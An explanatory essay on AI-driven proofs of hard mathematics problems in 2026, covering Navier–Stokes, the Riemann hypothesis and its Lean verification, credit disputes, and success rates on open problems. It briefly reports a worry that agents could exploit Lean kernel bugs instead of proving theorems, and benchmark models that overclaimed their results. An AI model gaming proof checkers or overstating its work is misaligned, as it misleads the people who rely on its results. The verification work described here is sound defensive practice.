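In June 2026, *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported that new results cast doubt on AI's promise for these equations. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a new model that soon did much better than its predecessors on mathematics. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the new model on all the ones still open and a few other important problems.

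According to OpenAI, staff divided the agents into groups, and agents within a group could communicate with each other. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff gave some groups statements A and B, and others C and D. They also assigned several "easier" problems, including whether the Euler equations can develop a singularity without any outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved this problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* gives the proof, which is a major result in its own right.

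The Euler proof convinced the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other problems, gave them the Euler proof to read, and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had grown to about 10,000 agents working at once and received this kind of guidance.

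The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra, a model already on sale, then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on Navier–Stokes alone. OpenAI executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). They also told reporters that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, reached the same figure by pricing 300 billion tokens, the total for all the problems the agents attempted, at Astra's public rate. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million.

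By OpenAI's account, the staff decided where to put effort and which of the agents' own results to share, but none of these decisions contained the mathematical idea of the proof. The decisions were still valuable, because without them most of the agents would have stayed on problems that, as far as anyone knows, the model couldn't solve that week.

### Buckmaster and Alpöge's project

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been pursuing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach for about a year. They were not working on behalf of their employers, and they used Claude and Codex throughout. According to Scientific American, progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had a Lean-verified proof a week later. Buckmaster called the first version that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I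 have ever read", and they began rewriting it so that a person could follow it.

A paper from the same project, on fluid seeping through a porous material such as sand, is unusually clear about who did what. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026) reports that Claude identified the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier proof and reproduced the argument. Claude and Codex also wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants, which is delicate in this kind of proof. But Claude's first version was overly complicated, and the mathematicians simplified it with many ideas of their own. This was much closer to an ordinary collaboration than OpenAI's run was, and it is hard to say how much of the result is owed to the models.

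Buckmaster and Alpöge had planned to spend several more weeks rewriting, but they published just before midnight on 7 September because they had learned that OpenAI knew of their progress. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about twelve hours later.

The two sides agree on some of what happened. OpenAI says it began its effort because of a rumour, which it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It contacted them on 6 September, after completing its own proof. It says it expected them to have solved Navier–Stokes too, and learned only then that they had solved the forced Euler problem. According to Willison, OpenAI then offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish first, or to let him write the paper about its result, but would not include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor. Buckmaster refused.

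Buckmaster's complaint is partly about how OpenAI described the work. By his account, OpenAI first told him that the model had been given only the problem statement. He then learned on a call that a team had been involved, that it had started with easier problems, and that Codex had written the prompt he was shown. He was also suspicious of the method, because almost nobody else was trying to solve the problem with a smooth force. He pointed out that he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and got no answer.

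OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Sébastien Bubeck said, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But the company also wrote that it was unlikely, though it could not rule it out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

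The public evidence doesn't settle whether the drafts helped, but it does limit how much they could have contributed. OpenAI's agents didn't need the drafts to find the forced approach, since C is part of the official problem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public. The agents also solved the Euler problem without a force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet done. The pair had no proof for Navier–Stokes itself, only an unverified one for a somewhat easier version, so the final step could not have come from them. However, a model that had learned from their drafts might have known that a smooth force was a promising idea, a useful hint when most experts were trying other approaches.

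The rumour that somebody had solved a Millennium Prize problem that summer was false, but it certainly helped, because believing it was enough for OpenAI to spend millions of dollars. Willison compares this with computer security, where a rumour that a program has a flaw is now enough for people to set agents looking for it. Human mathematicians also work harder on a problem when they hear that a solution exists, but they can't assign 10,000 colleagues to it within hours.

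### The unforced problem

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, the result that Silvestre and many others had wanted. It shows that A and B are false. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes their approach as one that experts had expected might work. The strategy is to find, by computer, an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern on smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution exists near it.

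This strategy belongs to the computer-assisted tradition that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had turned away from, so the routes of the two Navier–Stokes proofs came from different people. AI was heavily involved here too. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the paper credits Claude with help throughout, and that Buckmaster said the text was unpolished because "after last time" they could not risk waiting. The 600,000 lines of Lean take the approximate flow as given, and the pair had not released the data for it as of 21 November, so readers could check the argument but not the numbers it starts from.

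They also posted a readable proof, written with Matei Coiculescu, that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without a force. Tao considered this the best understood of the results announced that day, ahead of the Navier–Stokes proof and well ahead of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Three other results

AI's autonomy, the share of the work it does without human direction, varies greatly between results. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is near the high end. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n variables, each true or false. A solver has to satisfy a list of conditions that each mention three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, so each additional variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods were known, but their running times still grew exponentially, like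 1.3^n. The hypothesis was that this is unavoidable. Refuting it requires a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, as in 2^√n.

In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Ten days later, OpenAI published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof in Lean. That two companies' models reached the same result in the same month suggests that it didn't depend on a hint from any particular person, although the influence of rumours can't be ruled out after September. Anthropic's claim of no human input covers only the core algorithm, and people soon improved on the results. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

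Google DeepMind's result on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from 2 December, involved more human direction. The conjecture concerns number systems in which a number may factor in more than one way. Among ordinary whole numbers, 6 factors into primes only as 2 × 3. If the square root of −5 is added to the system, 6 is also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of the four factors can be broken down further. The class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorisation. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often each possible class group would occur.

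A team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems. A mathematician's guidance can include telling the agents which lemma to try next or which line of argument is hopeless, so a guided proof is weaker evidence of what the agents could have done alone.

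OpenAI's work on quantum Yang–Mills theory owes a great deal to people who took no part in it. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it successfully for decades, but they rely on rules of thumb to remove infinite quantities from their calculations, and nobody had proved that a consistent mathematical object lies behind them. OpenAI's computer-checked proof of 26 October shows that such an object exists in the four dimensions of space and time. This solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, still open, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

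A committee of five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof depends on. Their complaint did not affect whether the proof was correct, but a reader who relied on the company's account would have overestimated how much of the argument was new.

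### Which kinds of help do human solvers need?

People contributed to these results by posing the problems, developing earlier theory, checking the proofs and steering the agents. Human solvers also depend on other people for most of this.

People posed all of the problems, but most famous human solvers also worked on problems posed by others. Wiles didn't pose Fermat's Last Theorem, and Perelman didn't pose the Poincaré conjecture. We normally give the solver full credit for the solution. The wording of a problem can still matter a great deal. If Fefferman had left the force out of statement C, OpenAI's proof would have been an impressive result, but it wouldn't have solved the problem he posed.

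Human solvers also rely on earlier theory, as Guth, Katz and Perelman did, but they can usually say whose work they used. They sometimes forget or give too little credit, but colleagues can ask them. The sources of a language model's ideas are much harder to trace, and OpenAI could not rule out that two of its customers had contributed to its model's training. This is a good reason to be careful about crediting ideas, but a weaker reason to doubt that the model solved the problem, because no earlier work contained the solution.

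AI systems may now need people less for checking proofs than for anything else. Referees' questions exposed a serious gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1993, and he needed Richard Taylor's help to repair it. OpenAI's agents had a Lean-checked proof of their theorem within a day of finding it. People still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean was the one Fefferman had asked for, but that is much less work than refereeing a 165-page paper.

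Understanding the proof took people much longer. Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University wrote a two-part explanation of OpenAI's argument, and in late November they wrote the simplified version that allows for a very weak force. They removed several stages of the original construction and replaced its endless series of corrections with a finite procedure. Tao, like Collas, thinks the main goal is understanding, and he wrote in September that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for it. But Lei and Ren did their work after the agents had solved the problem, so it didn't contribute to the solution.

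Steering is the one kind of help that experienced human solvers often do without. A doctoral student may need a supervisor to suggest a problem, recommend an approach and say when to give up, but an established mathematician is expected to make these decisions alone. Wiles, for example, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in near secrecy for seven years. OpenAI's staff made several decisions of this kind for the agents, and Pagano probably made more detailed ones.

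Part of this steering doesn't seem to require a person. In July's work on the cycle double cover conjecture, a main agent did much of the steering, and in September Codex collected each group's insights. The staff's own contribution was mostly the decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler proof. A manager with a good sense of the field could have made that decision without knowing how to prove either theorem.

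Expert steering is harder to replace, because an expert's suggestion may contain the idea that the agents lacked. The only way to find out whether it did is to run the same agents without the expert and see how often they succeed. Neither Google DeepMind nor Buckmaster and Alpöge have reported such a comparison, so the strongest evidence that a model can succeed without an expert is the core algorithm for 3-SAT, which Claude found with nobody guiding it.

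## How was the Riemann hypothesis proved, and does an unreadable proof count as a solution?

A human expert, Levent Alpöge, chose the approach used to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He said Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". On 20 November 2026 he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which nobody, including him, could explain from beginning to end.

### What Riemann conjectured

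The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts out as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, for example, the terms add up to π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that the function also equals a product, with one factor, 1/(1 − p^(−s)), for each prime p. The sum and the product are equal because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, as Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. The sum runs over all whole numbers and the product only over primes, so facts about the function are also facts about the primes.

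The sum has a definite value only when s is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and it has infinitely many other zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these other zeros all have real part 1/2, which puts them on one vertical line. He had set aside the search for a proof after "some fleeting vain attempts" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

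Mathematicians can estimate how many primes there are up to any given number. Each zero adds a wave to the error in that estimate, and the farther right the zero lies, the faster its wave grows. If the hypothesis is true, the error is as small as possible.

A weighted count of the primes illustrates this. The count is the sum of Λ(n) × (y/n − 1) over all whole numbers n from 1 to y, where Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. The total should be close to y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is about 0.577. For y = 1,000,000, this formula gives about 12.2 million, and if the hypothesis is true, the actual total is within 50 of the formula's exact value. The hypothesis also implies that the error grows no faster than √y, whereas a single zero with real part 0.9 would let it grow like y^0.9.

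Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover.

### How the proof works

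The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in the 1960s to prove a version of the hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. The method limits how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/m solutions. If D = 1,000 and m = 10, it has at most 100.

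It is hard to do the same with ordinary whole numbers, because finding a repeated zero means taking a derivative, and one can't differentiate a whole number. Alpöge and Claude replaced each repeat with a "theta lift", an operation that turns highly symmetric functions of one kind into highly symmetric functions of another, and chained the lifts together. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the two found the idea of a chain by working on a simpler problem, but Claude suggested how long to make it. For a sum over numbers up to X, it proposed about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

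*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. The lifts, together with other tools from modern number theory, put a ceiling on errors like the one in the weighted count. On stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes, a combination of such errors stays below a power of x, and one can bring the exponent as close to 1/2 as one likes.
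2. A zero to the right of the line, say with real part 0.6, would make the error swing up and down by about x^0.6. The stretches are long enough to include upward swings, which would break through the ceiling, so there is no such zero.
3. The nontrivial zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line. Since there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first step. Tao wrote on the day of the announcement that the proof seemed, from a very early look, to use the full power of the Langlands program, a large body of theory that links number theory to symmetric functions.

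Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. It begins with a formula related to Stepanov's method that OpenAI had published, so he and Claude built partly on another company's AI results. He also wrote that, before Claude took over, he had steered the work towards a setting resembling the toy problem. Nobody has reported whether Claude would have succeeded without him.

### Checking 17 million lines

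The archive contains 175,187 files and is about seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Only one file has any comments. Alpöge's announcement also mentioned a version in ordinary prose that had run past 250,000 pages, which he had decided not to publish. Thomas Bloom said this length surprised him more than the claim itself. But on 23 November Alpöge said the 250,000 pages had been a joke and apologised for the confusion, according to Adrien (2026) in *Hypothèse de Riemann*. The joke does not affect the Lean proof, but the page count does not measure the argument's length.

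Kevin Buzzard had happened to publish four tests for AI-written Lean proofs nine days before the volunteers needed them, as KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) notes. The volunteers applied all four within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. *Is the formal statement right?* Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. It states that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the project behind it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published more than a year before the proof, so Alpöge could not have worded the statement to suit himself.
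2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same output file.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement. Two independent programs compared this with the theorem in Alpöge's archive and found that they matched.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several independently written checkers accepted it. They worked from an exported copy that could not run any malicious code hidden in the original.

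Using several checkers matters more than it used to. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, including in Lean's kernel, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this without being asked. But the worry led him to write a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false theorem. He had just finished it when the Riemann proof appeared, as he recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Con-leche accepted all five of Alpöge's theorems in a little over three minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

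Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, documented in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). Both he and Sutherland used Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, whose model had helped write the proof. This does not make the checks circular, because the agent only ran the checkers and anyone can repeat the runs without it. Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before the announcement. Alpöge denied any connection, but the timing hardly matters because people can repeat the checks instead of relying on his word.

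The Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" on 21 November, while a few of the slowest checks were still running. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. All six checkers that Rubinstein tried accepted it.

### Forecasts and a rival proof

TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) recalls that in October, after an AI system had proved a weaker result about where the zeros can lie, Tao predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the projected date was still in the 2040s in July and had moved to 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many forecasters there rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than the site showed.

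These forecasts already assumed that AI would greatly speed up progress. At the 1% yearly chance that Hisano and Sornette found for famous conjectures, the probability of a proof by 2050 would have been only about 21%. Claude was no better at predicting its own success. When asked about a 40-day window, it put the probability of a proof at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Aaronson did better at dinner on 19 November. When asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, he answered that one couldn't be sure of such things any more.

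Forecasters may have since overcorrected. On one betting market, the odds that anyone will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, pointed out that for decades before an AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, people had named it as the test for very capable AI.

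On the same day as Alpöge, the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo announced a draft proof of his own. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) reports that he says he used no AI. His 940-page manuscript takes a different approach. Mowshowitz reported on 25 November that, by Masullo's own account, it was far from ready and had a number of problems.

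If the draft is correct, a person working without AI came very close to solving the problem first, and the gap between AI and the best human mathematicians was smaller than it looked that week. But people announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all of them are wrong, so for now the draft is very weak evidence of this. Specialists may need months or years to referee its 940 pages of difficult prose, whereas volunteers confirmed the 17 million lines of Lean in Alpöge's proof in a day.

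### What mathematicians have learned from it

Volunteers first tried to shrink the archive. They found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code, and that the rest builds the tools for it, including whole theories that Mathlib had never contained. Deleting code that the theorems never use would have shrunk the archive by only about 8% at most.

Sernau's group instead rewrote the proof in two versions. One has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and an ordinary computer can check it in an hour or two. The other has about 300,000 lines, with notes and a guide for human readers. Jay estimates that the shorter version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but he scaled this down from Alpöge's joking figure of 250,000 pages, so it is no more reliable than that figure.

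Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and two simpler estimates. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. Even with three companies' models, he could not turn the Lean code into a complete explanation in two days, though that is very little time.

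*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a shorter account, appeared on 2 December. Its derivation examines the weighted sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), which are enough to reveal any zero to the right of the line. It also takes the key arithmetic estimate as given.

After two weeks, mathematicians could explain why a certain inequality implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they could only point to the code to show why the inequality is true. The part they could explain uses fairly familiar analysis, and most of the new ideas are presumably in the proof of the inequality.

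### Truth or understanding?

One reason to call this a solution is that it answers Riemann's question by showing that the zeros lie on the line. Another is that thousands of published theorems assume his hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof. Somebody has already combined the result with an earlier Lean proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ × n × log log n.

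On the other side, *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This matters because most number theorists already believed the hypothesis, so confirmation alone told them little. Peter Sarnak, a leading expert, had said in April that the hypothesis had no knockout consequences. Specialists wanted a proof mainly for its methods, which they hoped to use on other problems.

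Tao had worried about this outcome before either of the year's famous proofs appeared. On 3 September he imagined a company using enormous computing power to solve the Navier–Stokes problem behind closed doors. As eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarizes it, the problem would be technically solved but mathematics would gain almost nothing. The Riemann proof only partly fits this description, because Alpöge published all of the code and intends to write a proper account, and Tao noted that there was at least a human author people could ask.

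The way mathematicians give credit makes the problem worse. Computational Complexity observed in September that people had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that others could follow. If the first proof earns all the credit, mathematicians have little reason to explain it. In a lecture that summer, Tao argued for giving less weight to being first and more to finding a theorem's "right proof". In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) makes a more specific proposal, which is to give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the sort of academic credit that a proof of an open problem has traditionally earned.

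Mathematicians have faced proofs before that nobody could take in. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours on any map. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them, because checking them by hand would have been far too much work. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, and some doubted it. Later versions were simpler but still needed a computer. Even so, textbooks call the result the four colour theorem, and nobody lists it as an open problem.

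The other precedent, the classification of finite simple groups, involved hardly any computing. It is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills more than 10,000 journal pages, and few people, if any, have read all of it. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but specialists later realised that one part was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Other mathematicians had used the theorem throughout those two decades.

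In both cases mathematicians accepted the result and kept looking for a better proof. If a solution had to be one that a single person can read and understand, the classification would not have counted either. It would be unfair to apply that standard only to proofs by AI systems.

Alpöge's proof differs from these precedents because, when he released it, no person had ever understood large parts of it. People understood Appel and Haken's strategy and left only the casework to a machine. Somebody understood each part of the classification, even if nobody understood the whole. But we can be much more confident that Alpöge's proof is correct than anyone could have been about the classification in 1983, when it had an unfilled gap.

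Alpöge and Claude therefore solved the problem Riemann posed. If a human mathematician had produced a proof that was certainly correct but nearly impossible to read, people would complain about the writing but still say the problem was solved. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects us to remember the result as the moment when AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. Yates may be right about finding proofs, but Alpöge initiated the work on this one, and the work of explaining it has barely begun.

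How much the proof adds to mathematics depends on whether the main inequality has a short explanation. If number theorists find one, they will probably have the new methods they hoped for, and the unreadable version will matter only to historians. If every explanation needs hundreds of pages of special constructions, the Riemann hypothesis will be more like the four colour theorem, which everyone accepts but many people still find unsatisfying.

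## How often do AI systems fail on open problems?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show how often AI systems fail, because people announce solutions and seldom list the problems their models couldn't solve. Ten announced solutions could come from twenty attempted problems, a success rate of 50%, or from ten thousand, a rate of 0.1%. A mathematician would have much more reason to try a model on an open problem if its success rate were 50% than if it were 0.1%.

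The FrontierMath list of open problems is partly meant to supply this missing number, which Epoch AI calls a "denominator". Without a denominator, it is hard to know how common the impressive results are among problems that mathematicians care about. The success rate also depends on whether one counts problems or attempts. A model that is given one problem and solves it in one of fifty runs has a success rate of 100% by problems and 2% by attempts.

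### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Mowshowitz reported that the model got a single prompt for most of them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot.

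The success rate is therefore 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%, if partial solutions count. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 complete solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried. On the other 94%, the model either found nothing worth publishing or solved only part of the problem.

About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Counting only those would lower the rate to 3.9%, but that is too strict because OpenAI was still adding Lean files when it published. A more serious difficulty is that the rate depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Easier problems or more computing per problem could explain the gap, so neither rate measures the model's general ability.

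Failed attempts also raise the cost of each solution. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that three hours of ChatGPT Pro costs between $100 and $1,000. But for each problem on which the model made progress, there were nearly ten on which it made none. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,700 and $17,000 per complete solution. The higher figure is about a few months' pay for a university postdoctoral researcher.

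OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). By 10 October it had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The 17 withdrawn or repaired manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but outsiders had had only four days to look for mistakes.

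The three withdrawals show how one error can invalidate several results. One of the most important papers in the release faces the same risk. It is about whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed either of them.

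### A strip without zeros

The best-known result in the release was about the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still unproved. The nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie in a vertical strip, with real parts between 0 and 1. Until October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zeros have real part above 7/8. Since the nontrivial zeros come in mirror pairs, none have real part below 1/8 either, so the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip. It also covers the Dirichlet L-functions.

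As a result, the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^40, there are about 10^38 primes and the error is at most about 10^35. Under the full Riemann hypothesis, the error would be at most about 10^20.

Specialists were impressed by the theorem, but it is less clear how original the proof is. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Another commenter found "nothing much" original in the proof. The paper does contain a new sieve (a way of counting numbers by filtering out the multiples of various primes), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods of comparison compatible. These judgements don't conflict, because Calegari was surprised that anyone could get so far without proving RH, and an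 unexpected combination of known methods can do that. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof made the result obsolete.

This theorem, the most celebrated in the release, did not come from the standard procedure, according to OpenAI. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing than the other results. It is therefore a poor example of what three hours of computing can produce, and it provides little evidence about the 9.3%.

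### The ten results of August

OpenAI's previous large release, in August 2026, didn't report how many problems the model had attempted. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" found by an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. One is a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, which said that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebraic object built out of them. OpenAI said that finding all the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. Willison read this as the cost of each solution, and noted that OpenAI didn't mention how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving them.

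Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote at the time that the company had tried other major problems, including Millennium Prize problems, without success, though it had not spent much on each. His remark appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In September theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour from "inside sources" that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions.

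Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the success rate was about 2%. At $200 per attempt, the whole effort would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per published solution, fifty times what the announcement suggests. But "a selection" could also mean that OpenAI had more solutions than it published, in which case the success rate was higher.

This 2% and the 5.9% from October don't show that OpenAI's models became three times as good in two months, because the problems were different and one of the two figures is a rumour.

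The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, mocked OpenAI for not having a control group. He had a point, because without one nobody could tell how much of the success was due to the new model. Levent Alpöge provided some better evidence when he gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Mowshowitz reports that it solved five within a day.

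Claude's result also shows that a success rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen. A model that solves 2% of open problems would usually solve none of ten chosen at random, and occasionally one. Claude solved five, so either its success rate on open problems in general was far higher than 2%, or different models can largely solve the same problems. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result, since people had been giving Claude unsolved problems for months with much less success. Testing a model on problems that a rival has just solved will therefore overstate its success rate on open problems in general.

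Failures also go out of date quickly. One of the ten results concerns games in which two players, who can't talk to each other, answer a referee's questions. If they can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning many copies at once should shrink exponentially as the number of copies grows. Ran Raz proved this for ordinary players, but players who share entangled quantum particles can coordinate in ways that ordinary players can't. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that their chance shrinks too, though his bound falls much more slowly. He tried GPT-5.5 on the exponential version about a month before the announcement, and it made little progress. Astra's proof of that version builds on his paper.

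### OpenProblemBench

OpenAI chose the problems and counted the results in both releases. For *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead gave seven models the same 82 problems, 46 from mathematics and 36 from theoretical physics. They took the problems from research papers and searched the later literature for solutions. For each problem, the model received the background, the progress so far and a list of references. It had up to twelve hours to submit one answer, and could run programs but not use the internet.

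Four models then judged whether each answer solved its problem fully, partly or not at all. They classed partial solutions as trivial, nontrivial or "breakthrough". A breakthrough removes a central obstacle without finishing the problem. The models also noted whether an answer overclaimed, for example by treating a check of finitely many cases as a proof for infinitely many.

| Model | Judged solved, average of the four judges | Lowest and highest judge | Answers that overclaimed, lowest and highest judge |
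|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 11.0–18.3% | 0–10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 6.1–8.5% | 4–9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.7% | 2.4–8.5% | 20–74% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.1% | 3.7–8.5% | 40–73% |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.5% | 1.2–7.3% | 16–72% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.7% | 1.2–4.9% | 30–93% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.4% | 1.2–3.7% | 37–100% |

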